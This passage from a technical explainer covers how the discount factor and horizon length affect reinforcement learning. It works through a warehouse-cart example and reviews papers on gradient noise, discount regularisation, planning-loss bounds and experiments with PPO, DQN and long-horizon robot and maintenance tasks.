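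Let s be the probability of completing the whole chain. When s is small, the average update is proportional to s. Its variance is also proportional to s, because almost all of the variation comes from the rare successes. The squared average divided by the variance is therefore proportional to s for one attempt and to Ns for a batch of N attempts, where Ns is the expected number of successes in the batch.

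If the model solves each problem with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, it completes a chain of 5 about 33% of the time, a chain of 20 about 1.2% of the time and a chain of 50 about 0.0014% of the time. To see ten successes, it would need about 30 attempts at the chain of 5, 870 at the chain of 20 and 700,000 at the chain of 50. The batch therefore has to grow exponentially with the length of the chain. Even without noise, the first updates would achieve exponentially less as the chain gets longer.

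Training on short chains first avoids this. By the time the model reaches step k, it usually gets the earlier steps right, so its success depends mainly on the new step. To complete H steps reliably, it must reduce the error rate at each step to about 1/H. Near that error rate, failures are the rare, informative events, and the batch size needs to grow only in proportion to H. This analysis assumes that, unlike in real language models, the skills specific to each step have separate parameters, so training on one step can't disturb another.

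Motwani and colleagues tested the idea with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, giving each method the same amount of computation. The table gives its accuracy on chains of one to five problems:

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
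| Short chains first, then longer | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

As the analysis predicts, training only on chains of five didn't improve accuracy on chains of four or five. The failure of the mixed training is harder to explain, because a fifth of its problems had only one step and gave plenty of successes, so something other than the signal-to-noise ratio must have contributed. The untrained model also completed only 35.1% of chains of two, compared with the 68.5% expected if errors were independent, so carrying a result forward seems to be a separate skill.

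The ratio in this analysis depends on the chance of completing the chain, not on how long it takes. The ratio falls when a payoff requires 600 further correct actions. A 600-step delay alone doesn't lower it in this way, for example when the cart damages a wheel that will break 600 steps later whatever the cart does next.

### How fast the noise grows with the horizon

How quickly noise grows depends on the task. For the digits, it grew in proportion to the horizon. For the chains of problems, it grew exponentially relative to the signal. In the key task, the noise depended on how much the apple rewards varied, which a designer can change without changing the delay.

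Recent papers on language-model agents make equally varied claims. These agents work in turns, each made up of a message or tool call and the response to it. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit-assignment methods, Zhang (2026) estimates that with a single success-or-failure reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one. That is reasonable if one turn decides the outcome and all 100 add noise to the same parameters. But if all 100 turns pushed the parameters equally hard in the same direction, the average update would be 100 times as long and its square 10,000 times as large, so the ratio would be 100 times better. Real tasks lie between these extremes.

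Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, derive a variance that grows almost in proportion to the number of turns. They assume that the return depends only weakly on any one action and that the slopes for different actions are nearly uncorrelated. They also argue that an accurate critic would not remove the dependence on length, because the update would still sum one random term per turn.

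Their alternative is *evolution strategies*, which makes one random change to all the parameters before each run and reinforces the changes that led to higher rewards. On Sudoku puzzles with 5 or 10 empty cells, which an agent filled in one at a time, evolution strategies did about as well as policy-gradient training. With 15 empty cells, its success rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than the best policy-gradient method's. The test set for each length had only 32 puzzles, so the difference is about four puzzles. The result fits the predicted effect of noise but is weak evidence for it.

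Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *From Outcomes to Actions* that the variance of an action's return can grow exponentially with the horizon. This can't be true of the success-or-failure rewards they use, because a reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25 however long the task is. But the signal can shrink exponentially, as it does in the mathematics chains, and the slope of the log-probability can become very large for unlikely actions.

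They make a stronger case about the fixed baseline in GRPO, which is the group's average reward. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time overall, but only 10% of the time after a failed web search. After such a search, the average squared difference between the reward and a baseline of 0.5 is 0.25. With a baseline of 0.1 it would be 0.09, and with no baseline it would be 0.10. The fixed baseline therefore makes updates for actions after the failed search noisier than using no baseline would. In a search task, Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the fixed baseline and the true chance of success could grow much larger as they allowed more turns. A critic that tracks the state could correct this, but it takes time to train.

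### Whether noise makes a policy short-sighted

Noise doesn't change the average update, so with enough data the algorithm can learn a distant consequence at the full weight the objective gives it. Hung and colleagues say that averaging over more episodes only defers the difficulty, because a more variable task can always cancel the gain. But for any one task, both the variance and the amount of data required are finite.

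With a limited budget, noise alone tends to make behaviour erratic rather than short-sighted. In the cart example, with γ = 1 and the same unrelated rewards over 1,000 steps, a shortcut that always breaks a wheel has a net effect of −19, and the ratio reaches 1 after about 11 shifts. If the shortcut breaks a wheel only 10% of the time, the expected loss is 2, the net effect is −1, and the ratio reaches 1 after about 4,000 shifts. After 1,000 shifts in this second case, the average update would favour avoiding the shortcut about 69% of the time and taking it about 31%.

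If the algorithm has the same budget but uses λ = 0.95 and a critic that doesn't account for wheel wear, the breakdown practically disappears from the estimate, and the variance of the unrelated rewards falls from 1,000 to about 9. The ratio reaches 1 after about 37 shifts, in favour of the shortcut. After 1,000 shifts, the algorithm would almost certainly reinforce the shortcut. Noise therefore shortens the horizon mainly because it leads developers to choose a lower γ or λ.

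Early noise can also have a lasting effect. For a policy that chooses A with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to p(1−p), because the algorithm can compare the two choices only if the cart tries both. If early noise pushes the probability of avoiding the shortcut from 50% down to 1%, the ratio falls to about 1/25 of its earlier value. The average update still favours avoiding the shortcut, but the algorithm needs far more data to learn to do so than it would have needed starting from 50%.

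Some training objectives also include terms that pull the policy towards a default. An *entropy bonus* rewards randomness in action choice, and a *KL penalty* penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy. These terms can outweigh a weak distant effect even without noise. With an entropy bonus of strength β and two choices that differ in value by Δ, the best policy favours the better choice with log-odds of Δ/β. At γ = 0.99, the certain wheel breakdown lowers the return by about 0.048. If the shortcut earned no extra parcel and β were 0.1, the best policy would avoid it only about 62% of the time.

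More data wouldn't change that percentage, because the bonus is part of the objective. In a short run, noise could further weaken the policy's response to the breakdown. The algorithm can calculate the bonus's effect directly from the action probabilities, with almost no noise, but it has to estimate the breakdown's effect from variable returns. This argument is based on the formulas, not on experiments, and its importance depends on β and Δ.

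### Patient agents with noisy forecasts

Economics has a similar account of how noise can look like impatience. *Myopia and Discounting*, by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, describes agents who care about the future as much as the present but can't forecast it accurately. Each agent estimates the value of a future event by imagining it. The estimate is noisy but right on average, and the agent combines it with a prior belief about what such events are usually worth.

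Suppose the prior belief has an average of zero and a variance of σ₀², and the noise in the forecast has a variance of σ₁²t for an event t steps away. The standard rule for combining them is to multiply the forecast by

D(t) = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ₁²t) = 1/(1+αt)

where α = σ₁²/σ₀². A distant forecast is less reliable, so the agent moves it closer to the prior average of zero. With α = 0.01, an event 100 steps away counts for half its value and an event 600 steps away for about 14%. An observer would see an agent that discounts the future, although it has no preference for earlier rewards. The function has the same form as the one that Fedus and colleagues derived from uncertainty about risk, but here it comes from uncertainty about value.

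The model predicts that agents discount less when they have more relevant experience or more time to think. Similarly, more data in reinforcement learning makes a distant consequence easier to learn, which can lengthen the behavioural horizon without changing γ.

The analogy fails at the step that produces the discounting. Gabaix and Laibson's agents shrink a forecast because they know it is unreliable. An ordinary policy gradient makes no such correction, so a noisy estimate of a distant effect is as likely to be too large as too small. A KL penalty pulls the policy towards a default, much as the prior does, but its strength is normally the same for near and distant consequences, so it does not produce the factor 1/(1+αt). A policy network that simply maps states to actions also has no counterpart to time to think, because its response to distant consequences is fixed once training ends.

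## Why a lower training discount can give a better long-run policy

When estimates of distant effects are unreliable, a developer can compensate by lowering γ, which reduces the influence of those estimates on training. Although it seems paradoxical, an agent may therefore collect more of the distant rewards if its training gave them less weight.

If the agent knew exactly how its actions affect the future, planning with the evaluation discount would give the best policy under that discount, and any other γ could at most match it. But real agents estimate the future from limited data, and the errors in those estimates add up over the horizon. Researchers call deliberately using a lower γ *discount regularisation*. In machine learning, regularisation means restricting a model so that it fits the noise in its training data less closely. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo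 and colleagues, 2024) notes that the practice is common in mobile health, medicine and education, particularly where data is scarce, and that some applications set γ to 0.

### Ten shortcuts, one of them harmful

Suppose the warehouse has ten shortcuts, and each earns the cart one extra parcel immediately. Nine do no damage. The tenth wears a wheel, which loses the cart two parcels on average 100 steps later. The owner values rewards equally whenever they arrive, so the evaluation discount is 1. The cart should take the nine and avoid the tenth, and each wrong decision reduces the total by one parcel.

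The cart estimates each shortcut's delayed cost by averaging n trial runs. If the random error in a single run has a standard deviation of 10, the error in the average has a standard deviation of 10/√n. Training multiplies the estimated cost by γ¹⁰⁰, and the cart avoids a shortcut if the result exceeds 1. The cart therefore avoids a shortcut if its estimated cost exceeds 1 when γ = 1, about 2 when γ = 0.993 and about 7.5 when γ = 0.98.

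With normally distributed errors, the expected loss over the ten decisions is:

| Runs per shortcut | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.993 | γ = 0.997 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.91 | 2.62 | 3.09 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.59 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 1,600 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |

With 25 runs and γ = 1, random errors lead the cart to avoid each harmless shortcut about 31% of the time. With γ = 0.98, discounting makes the delayed penalty negligible, so the cart takes all ten shortcuts and loses only 1. The best of the four discounts rises from 0.98 to 1 as the data increases. More data doesn't help at γ = 0.98 because the loss comes from the discounted objective, not from errors in the estimates.

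The lower discount works here because most shortcuts are harmless. If nine were harmful and one harmless, with 25 runs γ = 0.98 would lose about 9, while γ = 1 would still lose 3.09. Lowering γ amounts to assuming that distant effects are small unless there is strong evidence otherwise.

### The planning-loss bound

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives a general account of this trade-off. An agent records n samples of what follows each action in each state and uses them to estimate the transition probabilities. It then finds the policy that would be best under a training discount γ if these estimates were correct. The *planning loss* is how much worse this policy does than the best possible one in the real environment under the evaluation discount, measured in the state where the difference is largest.

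Write H for the nominal horizon of the training discount, Hₑ for that of the evaluation discount, and R for the largest reward. If rewards are known and never negative, and γ is no higher than the evaluation discount, then with probability at least 1−p,

planning loss ≤ R (Hₑ − H) + 2R H² √( ln(2SAΠ/p) / 2n )

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and Π the number of policies that could be optimal at γ.

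The term R(Hₑ − H) bounds the bias from using a lower γ in an accurate model. It is the most reward the agent could overlook by using the shorter horizon, and it is zero when the two discounts are equal.

The other term bounds the loss from estimation error. Values lie between 0 and RH, so the error in an average of n sampled values is roughly proportional to RH/√n. Errors in each step's prediction can add up over the horizon, which contributes another factor of H. The logarithm appears because the bound has to hold for every state, action and candidate policy at once. More data shrinks this term, so the γ that minimises the bound rises.

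The bound gets the direction right but is too loose to estimate the size of the loss. Take ten states, two actions, R = 1, an evaluation discount of 0.99 and p = 0.05, and set Π to its maximum of 1,024. With 10,000 samples per state and action, the bound reaches its minimum of about 95 at a horizon of about 9.6 steps, or γ ≈ 0.90, but no policy could lose more than 100 anyway. With a hundred times as much data, the horizon that minimises the bound rises to about 96 steps, and the bound still guarantees only that the loss is below about 52.

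### Why fewer policies can be optimal

Π is the number of policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities, with the rewards fixed. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in some state action A gives an immediate reward of 1 and action B gives 0.8. B can be better only if the discounted rewards that follow it total at least 0.2 more than those that follow A. At γ = 0.1, these totals can differ by at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. No transition probabilities could then make B optimal, so no error in estimating them could lead the agent to choose it.

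At γ = 0 only immediate rewards count, so exactly one policy can be optimal if no state has a tie. Jiang and colleagues prove that raising γ never removes a policy from the set of policies that can be optimal. Their proof uses a slower version of the environment. For example, if a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9, one can build an environment where the state changes on only one step in 11 on average. Policies rank the same in this slower environment at γ = 0.99 as in the original at γ = 0.9, so the same policy is optimal.

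For γ close enough to 1, at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies can be optimal, as long as the best available reward differs between states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024. An agent choosing from a larger set is more likely to find a policy that fits the errors in its data.

### The best discount rises with data

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount of 0.99. They generated datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 recordings, each with ten random actions, and planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99. Fifty recordings give about 25 samples per state-action pair.

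In the problem plotted as typical, the planning loss first fell and then rose as γ increased, and with more data the minimum moved to a higher γ. In a related test that shows the overfitting directly, the chosen policy looked steadily better in the estimated model as γ rose, but beyond some point it did worse in the real environment.

Averaged over all the problems, the best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. Those averages are probably too low, because Jiang and colleagues picked at random when several discounts led to equally good policies. The average would therefore be below 0.99 even if 0.99 were always among the best. The rise with data is more reliable, since dataset size and the best γ were positively correlated in almost all of the problems.

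The same pattern appeared in an agent with a correct simulator but limited time to search it. On RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, the agent sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before acting. It always earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

### An older argument from Tetris

A compact value function can also introduce error, because it may be unable to represent the true values however much data it is trained on. Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, studied this case after an odd result in the video game Tetris. Every cleared line counts equally, so the natural discount is 1. But an algorithm that estimated values from a standard set of board features cleared about 4,000 lines per game when trained with γ = 1 and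 slightly more than 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88.

They bound the loss by the sum of a discount error and an approximation error. The discount error is R(Hₑ − H), as before. For the approximation error, they assume each update misses its target by at most a fraction ε of the largest possible value, RH. The standard bounds then give an approximation error of at most 2γεRH³.

In Petrik and Scherrer's numerical example, the evaluation discount is 0.9, ε is 0.01 and the largest reward is 10. Training at 0.9 gives a bound of 180 on the policy's loss, training at about 0.77 gives 69, and training at 0 gives 90. No policy could lose more than 100, so the bound of 180 is uninformative. Petrik and Scherrer point out that the bound is very loose near γ = 1, where it grows with the cube of the horizon while the true error grows at most linearly. A fall in the bound therefore doesn't prove that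 the policy improves.

They offer a second explanation based on how rarely Tetris gives rewards. A piece covers four squares and a row has ten, so the player clears a line about once every 2.5 pieces, while approximation errors enter at every step. Lowering γ can then remove more accumulated error than reward. If the true discount is 0.99, their refined bound predicts a benefit from lowering γ to 0.89 or less when the approximation error is at least 40% of the value of earning the maximum reward at every step. An error that large would mean a very poor approximation, so the theory explains the direction of the Tetris result better than its size.

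### A hidden penalty on large values

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show what a lower γ does inside temporal-difference learning. Let γₑ be the evaluation discount. The usual error with a lower γ is r + γV(s′) − V(s), which one can rewrite as

(γ/γₑ) × [ (γₑ/γ) r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ) V(s) ]

The expression in brackets is the error at the higher discount γₑ, with rewards scaled up slightly and an extra term at the end. That term is the slope of a penalty on the squared value estimate, ((γₑ−γ)/2γ) V(s)². Learning with a lower γ therefore produces exactly the same sequence of parameters as learning with γₑ, scaled rewards, a smaller step size and this penalty.

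In the earlier example, the cart makes an unrewarded move from a square with a prediction of 3.0 to one with a prediction of 3.4. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the first square's estimate rises by 0.1 × (3.06 − 3.0) = 0.006. With γₑ = 0.99, the error is 0.366. The penalty reduces it to 0.066, and multiplying by the smaller step size of about 0.091 again gives 0.006.

The penalty resembles L2 regularisation, a standard method that penalises the squares of a model's parameters. For a table with one estimate per state, the two are the same if the data covers all states equally. Otherwise, the penalty on each estimate is weighted by how often its state appears in the data. Rarely visited states get little regularisation, although their estimates are the least reliable, and unvisited states get none.

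Amit and colleagues tested when the penalty helps, using random 4 × 4 grids and an evaluation discount of 0.99. They mostly measured the accuracy of the value estimates and found that three properties of the data mattered:

- *Sample size.* A lower γ reduced the error substantially when the agent had only a few recordings of 50 steps, and helped less as the number grew.
- *Uniformity.* With 400 sampled transitions, lowering γ helped most when the samples covered the states evenly. Ordinary L2 regularisation showed the same pattern.
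- *Mixing speed.* A process mixes slowly if its current state depends on where it started for a long time. Lowering γ helped more with slow mixing, probably because short recordings then represent the whole task poorly.

The result on mixing speed should be interpreted cautiously, because Amit and colleagues cite earlier work by Kakade showing that a low γ introduces less bias when mixing is fast, and one remark in their paper suggests that fast mixing favours lower discounts. Slow mixing can make estimates noisier, which favours a low γ, but it can also make the effects of actions last longer, and a low γ gives little weight to those later effects. In these tests, the agent had only two recordings of 50 steps, so noise probably mattered more.

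Lowering γ also helped when the agent used its estimates to improve a policy, and combining a lower γ with L2 regularisation could work considerably better than either alone. The benefit also appeared with neural networks on simulated robots, though it varied widely between tasks.

### Where a single lower discount goes wrong

Building on their conference paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (2023), Rathnam and colleagues use another equivalence to explain the drawbacks of this kind of regularisation. If the evaluation discount is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.9, its optimal policy is the same as if it had planned with 0.99 in a world where it jumps to a random state on average once every 11 steps. The probabilities of landing in each state can be anything, as long as they don't depend on where the agent was or what it did.

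The jump has the same chance and the same average value after every action, so it adds the same constant to each action's value and leaves their ranking unchanged. The ordinary transition keeps a weight of 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9.

A jump would also replace the cart's wheel with one in a random condition. If such jumps came about every 11 steps, the agent would gain little by protecting the wheel from a breakdown 600 steps away.

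One can also describe the jumps as imaginary data. A Bayesian statistician might add ten imaginary observations to every state and action to express a prior belief about where actions lead. These would make up half the evidence for an action with ten real observations and about 1% for one with 1,000. A lower γ instead adds imaginary observations in proportion to the real ones:

imaginary observations = ((γₑ − γ)/γ) × real observations

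With discounts of 0.99 and 0.9, the factor is 0.1, so an action with ten observations gets one imaginary observation and an action with 1,000 gets 100. Rathnam and colleagues describe this as stronger regularisation where there is more data. Imaginary observations make up about 9% of the evidence for both actions, but the objection still holds because that share should fall as evidence accumulates.

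The imaginary data also has the same distribution of next states for every action. That is a poor assumption in a warehouse, where driving north and driving south lead to different squares.

Their remedy is to choose the share of imaginary data separately for each state and action, to minimise the expected error in the transition probabilities. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability in a ten-state problem, and the imaginary data covers all ten states evenly, the best share is 1.25/(1.25 + number of observations), or 11% with ten observations and 0.1% with 1,000. If the outcome is certain, the best share is zero.

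In their simulations, a fixed amount of imaginary data worked better than a lower γ across the environments tested, and choosing a separate share for each action worked better than using a single global share. However, the formula requires the true transition probabilities, and the agent has only uncertain estimates of them. More accurate probabilities don't guarantee a better policy, because some errors affect decisions more than others. A version that regularised values directly, without a model of the environment, did worse than a single global share.

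Another approach varies the horizon by state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how quickly its model's errors add up around each state and plans fewer steps ahead where they add up quickly.

### What the task contributes

The bound from Jiang and colleagues depends on the number of states and the size of the rewards, but not on how much actions influence the future. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, study that influence for agents with an accurate model. Lefebvre and Durand use two measures to extend the analysis to estimated models. *Action variation* is the most that the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. *Value variation* is the largest difference in value between any two states under the optimal policy.

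If action variation is zero, the agent can't influence later states, so γ = 0 loses nothing. A recommendation system would then be justified in considering only the next click, as long as today's recommendations don't affect tomorrow's opportunities. Small value variation also limits the harm from a lower training discount. With a Blackwell discount factor of 0.99, a training discount of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the earlier bound allows a bias of up to 90. If no two states differ in value by more than 1 at γ = 0.9, the newer bound allows at most 9.

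The newer bound is tighter only when the estimated model is accurate enough. Computing it also requires the true model, so developers can use it to guide their judgement but not to calculate a value for γ.

Lefebvre and Durand also argue that short horizons suit agents that can't see the full state. They generated 10,000 random ten-state problems and merged the states into fewer and fewer observations. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as they merged more states, and it reached 0 when the agent could see nothing.

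These calculations depend on a strong simplifying assumption in the merged model that, after each step, the agent is equally likely to be in any of the states that look the same. If the cart can't see wheel wear, the merged model doesn't track whether it took the shortcut. The shortcut then appears to do no delayed harm, but the real wheel still breaks. A low γ may therefore be optimal in the merged model and work badly in the warehouse. Lefebvre and Durand did find some support in a pole-balancing task, where moderate sensor noise could make a shorter horizon better, although the longest horizon they tried was best without noise.

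### Choosing the discount from the data

Since none of the bounds gives a usable number, Jiang and colleagues suggest cross-validation, a standard way to tune settings. The developer divides the recorded transitions into three parts, estimates a model from two of them, and plans in it with each candidate γ. The developer then estimates a second model from the remaining part and uses it to score the resulting policies under the evaluation discount. After repeating this with each part held back in turn, the developer keeps the γ with the best average score.

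On 10,000 random problems, no fixed γ did best at every dataset size, but cross-validation came close to the best fixed value at each size. Cross-validation scores can be misleading when the held-out set is small, because a model built from few observations has too little randomness and may make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

A gap between the training and evaluation discounts can therefore be deliberate and useful. Two developers with the same task and long-term goal may rightly choose different values of γ because one has more data. A developer who collects more data may also need to raise γ, even though the goal hasn't changed. A developer who cares about distant rewards may still train with a low γ because they don't trust the agent's estimates of those rewards.

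## What happens when the discount factor is varied

Raising γ gives distant rewards more weight, but it also makes returns noisier and the critic harder to train. An experiment that trains the same agent at several values of γ measures these effects together, so it can show which value worked best in one set-up but rarely why it did.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison scores every policy by the same measure, such as the number of parcels delivered in a whole shift. Scoring each policy by its own discounted return would be misleading, because a cart that earned 1 at every step would score about 100 at γ = 0.99 and about 1,000 at γ = 0.999 for the same work. Each value of γ also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because a single run may go well or badly by luck.

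Deciding what to do with the other settings is harder. Leaving them unchanged can favour γ = 0.99, because they were usually chosen for that value. If the critic's predictions become ten times larger, its squared errors can become a hundred times larger, and a learning rate that suited the old values may not suit the new ones. In PPO, keeping λ at 0.95 also limits what the comparison tests, because the weights in the advantage estimate then fall almost as fast at γ = 1 as at γ = 0.99. Retuning everything for each γ avoids these problems but takes much more computation.

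Stopping all runs at the same point in training can also favour a low γ, because a critic with a higher γ often needs more updates before distant rewards affect its predictions for early states.

Training with a low γ can also fail when the discounted objective has the right optimal policy. If a corridor's only reward is at the far end, walking there is the best policy for any γ above 0. But a low γ can make the values of states far from the reward too similar for the critic to rank correctly.

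Scoring each policy under both the training discount and the evaluation discount can help distinguish a bad objective from poor learning. If a policy trained at γ = 0.99 scores best on the discounted measure but badly on the undiscounted one, it has learned its training objective well, but that objective is the wrong one. If another policy beats it on both measures, poor learning is at least part of the problem.

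### Robots with 15 zones to visit

Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, made this comparison with simulated robots that drive between marked zones. They designed three tasks of up to 2,000 steps:

- In PointTSP, the robot has to visit 15 zones. It earns 1 for each new zone, plus 0.01 for every step left when it finishes.
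- TimedTSP adds a deadline to each zone, and the episode ends if the robot misses one.
- In ColourMatch, a zone changes colour when the robot visits it, and the robot has to make six zones the same colour.

Li and colleagues trained ordinary PPO on three tasks, with a new random map in every episode. They used γ = 0.99, 0.9975 and 1, which correspond to nominal horizons of 100 steps, 400 steps and infinity. Lower values of γ gave better final results in all three tasks, even though the goal was the highest undiscounted return. They note that earlier work, including a large study of on-policy training by Andrychowicz and colleagues, had also found undiscounted training unstable.

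To find out why, they ran fixed policies 20 times from the same starting point. At γ = 1, the variance of the return rose steeply with episode length, while at γ = 0.99 it stayed fairly low. They then changed the critic to predict the spread of returns as well as the average, which makes it learn more cautiously from states with very variable returns. With this change, PPO at γ = 1 did about as well as ordinary discounted PPO in two tasks and better in TimedTSP. The change did not help at γ = 0.99. Much of the disadvantage of γ = 1 therefore came from how the critic handled noisy returns, although ordinary PPO at γ = 0.99 still generally needed less data to learn.

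The table gives average returns over 500 episodes, calculated separately with each discount. Zone-goals is a two-level agent in which one policy picks the next zone and another drives there.

| Agent and training γ | PointTSP, scored at 0.99 | PointTSP, scored at 1 | TimedTSP, scored at 0.99 | TimedTSP, scored at 1 | ColourMatch, scored at 0.99 | ColourMatch, scored at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
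| Ordinary PPO, 0.99 | 1.13 | 23.48 | 1.12 | 14.15 | 0.60 | 16.45 |
| PPO with changed critic, 1 | 0.66 | 23.36 | 0.67 | 16.19 | 0.32 | 16.33 |
| Zone-goals, 1 | 0.81 | 24.24 | 0.91 | 21.95 | 0.93 | 18.95 |

In TimedTSP, ordinary PPO had the highest discounted return and the lowest undiscounted return, so it had successfully optimised the wrong objective. In ColourMatch, Zone-goals beat PPO on both measures, so discounting can't be the only reason for PPO's lower score there.

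The robots' routes show the same problem. On one TimedTSP map, two zones were close to their deadlines at the start. The agents trained at γ = 1 went straight to them, but those trained at γ = 0.99 went to the nearest zone first, and most soon failed. In PointTSP, the agents trained with discounting reached the first few zones quickly but often left outlying ones until the end, so they took longer overall.

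At γ = 0.99, this incentive is so strong that a robot could improve its discounted return by giving up all later zones to reach one zone at step 30 instead of step 100. Reaching that zone earlier adds 0.37 to the return, while reaching another zone every 100 steps from step 200 onward adds only about 0.21 in total.

Zone-goals trained its upper policy at γ = 1 without the instability of ordinary PPO. That policy makes one decision per trip rather than one per step, so it makes far fewer decisions before the episode ends. Fewer decisions were not enough on their own, because Li and colleagues also tried two-level agents that had to discover their own skills, again with an undiscounted upper policy, and the better ones only matched ordinary PPO. Zone-goals had an advantage over these agents because its designers had specified which places mattered.

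### Tuning a genetic algorithm

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, tried a wider range of discounts on a task with a known best policy. In this task, a genetic algorithm searches for a hidden string of n bits by testing altered copies of its best guess. At each step, the agent decides how many copies to make. Its reward is the increase in correct bits minus the number of copies tested. At γ = 1, the rewards in a successful search add up to a fixed amount minus the total number of tests, so the undiscounted training objective matches the evaluation measure exactly.

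They suspected that agents fail when the nominal horizon is shorter than the episode. At γ = 0.99, the nominal horizon is 100 steps, while a good policy needs about 67 steps when n = 50 and about 150 when n = 100. With this discount factor, double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimation, matched a policy derived from theory at n = 50 but was 8% worse at n = 100.

They then varied γ and left the other settings at their defaults. They also tried a shifted reward, which subtracts a constant at every step to encourage exploration. The table gives the average number of tests divided by n for the best policy found, so lower is better.

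| γ | Ordinary reward, n = 100 | Ordinary reward, n = 300 | Shifted reward, n = 100 | Shifted reward, n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.71 | 8.21 | 6.72 | 7.26 |
| 0.99 | 6.44 | 8.62 | 5.44 | 5.99 |
| 0.995 | 5.86 | 7.20 | 5.53 | 6.19 |
| 0.9998 | 5.51 | 6.13 | 5.61 | 6.37 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 6.03 | 5.63 | 6.28 |

The theory-derived policy scores 5.93 at n = 100 and 6.30 at n = 300, while the best possible scores are 5.31 and 5.75, respectively.

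With the ordinary reward, the highest discount factors were clearly best, as Nguyen and colleagues had predicted. Picking the best policy from each set of runs can hide unstable training, so they also measured performance throughout training. For n = 100, that measure improved too, from 4.3 at γ = 0.99 to 1.0 at γ = 1 (lower is again better). They still describe learning at high discount factors as fairly unstable.

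At γ = 0.99 and n = 300, shifting the reward improved the score from 8.62 to 5.99 (lower is better) without lengthening the nominal horizon, so the horizon alone can't explain the poor result with the ordinary reward. Exploration seems to have been a large part of the problem, and either a higher γ or a shifted reward could help with it.

With the shifted reward, raising γ above 0.99 made the results worse. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the shift makes the values too large. In a task that never ended, subtracting 3 from the reward at each step would lower every value by 300 at γ = 0.99 and by 15,000 at γ = 0.9998. But the gradients they measured at n = 100 grew to about the same size for every γ from 0.99 to 1, so large gradients don't explain why 0.99 worked best.

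The shift also changes the objective, which may be part of the reason. Subtracting 3 per step at γ = 1 penalises a 300-step search by 300 more than a 200-step one, even if both use the same number of tests. At γ = 0.99, the difference is about 25. A higher γ therefore gives the agent a stronger incentive to save steps, even though the evaluation doesn't count them. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

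With the same rewards, PPO did roughly as well as double DQN at γ = 0.9 but fell behind from γ = 0.995 upward. Its learning curves did not improve at higher discount factors. With rewards divided by n, however, its best policies did improve as γ rose on the three smaller problems. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difficulty to noisy returns, but Li and colleagues' modified critic didn't seem to help here.

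They then tuned seven PPO settings together, which comes closer to a fair comparison. The tuned values were γ = 0.986 and λ = 0.705, which together give a time constant of only about 3 steps. Training became more stable, but the policies were no better on the larger problems. The search didn't allow λ above 0.99 and didn't tune the other settings separately for each γ, so it doesn't show how well PPO could do at γ = 1.

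### Bearings that the agent leaves to fail

Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026), in *Planning or Learning*, studied a problem much like that of the cart's wheel. Six machine bearings wear out after 515 to 2,803 steps, and a crew can service one bearing per step. Running a bearing costs 1 per step, a service costs 25, and a failure costs between 100 and 10,000, depending on the version of the problem. Each episode lasts 8,000 steps.

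Lee and colleagues trained DQN at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, with three seeds for each. At every penalty up to 5,000, the agent let all six bearings fail under both discount factors. At 10,000, an average of 5.7 bearings failed at γ = 0.99 and 5.3 at γ = 0.999. When the agent saw only a coarse health category for each bearing, the order reversed, with 5.3 failures at γ = 0.99 and 6.0 at γ = 0.999. Lee and colleagues suggest that failures lie too far beyond the nominal horizon to affect the agent's decisions, but they call this a plausible heuristic rather than a proof.

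In most of these results, letting the bearings fail is cheaper than preventing every failure, so those results don't show neglect. A failed bearing has no further running costs, and the cost model doesn't count the work lost. Letting all six bearings fail adds up to 7,534 in running costs plus six penalties. At a penalty of 5,000, the total is 37,534, compared with 49,176 for a plan with no failures. Preventing every failure becomes cheaper only when the penalty exceeds about 6,900, so among the penalties tested, costly neglect can appear only at 10,000.

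Even there, discounting doesn't explain why the agent neglects the bearings. The agent can observe how much life each bearing has left, so it could wait until the last step before a failure to service it. Discounting over one step hardly reduces the failure penalty of 10,000. Servicing the bearing costs 25, plus about 100 in discounted running costs at γ = 0.99 or about 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Both discounted objectives therefore favour servicing it.

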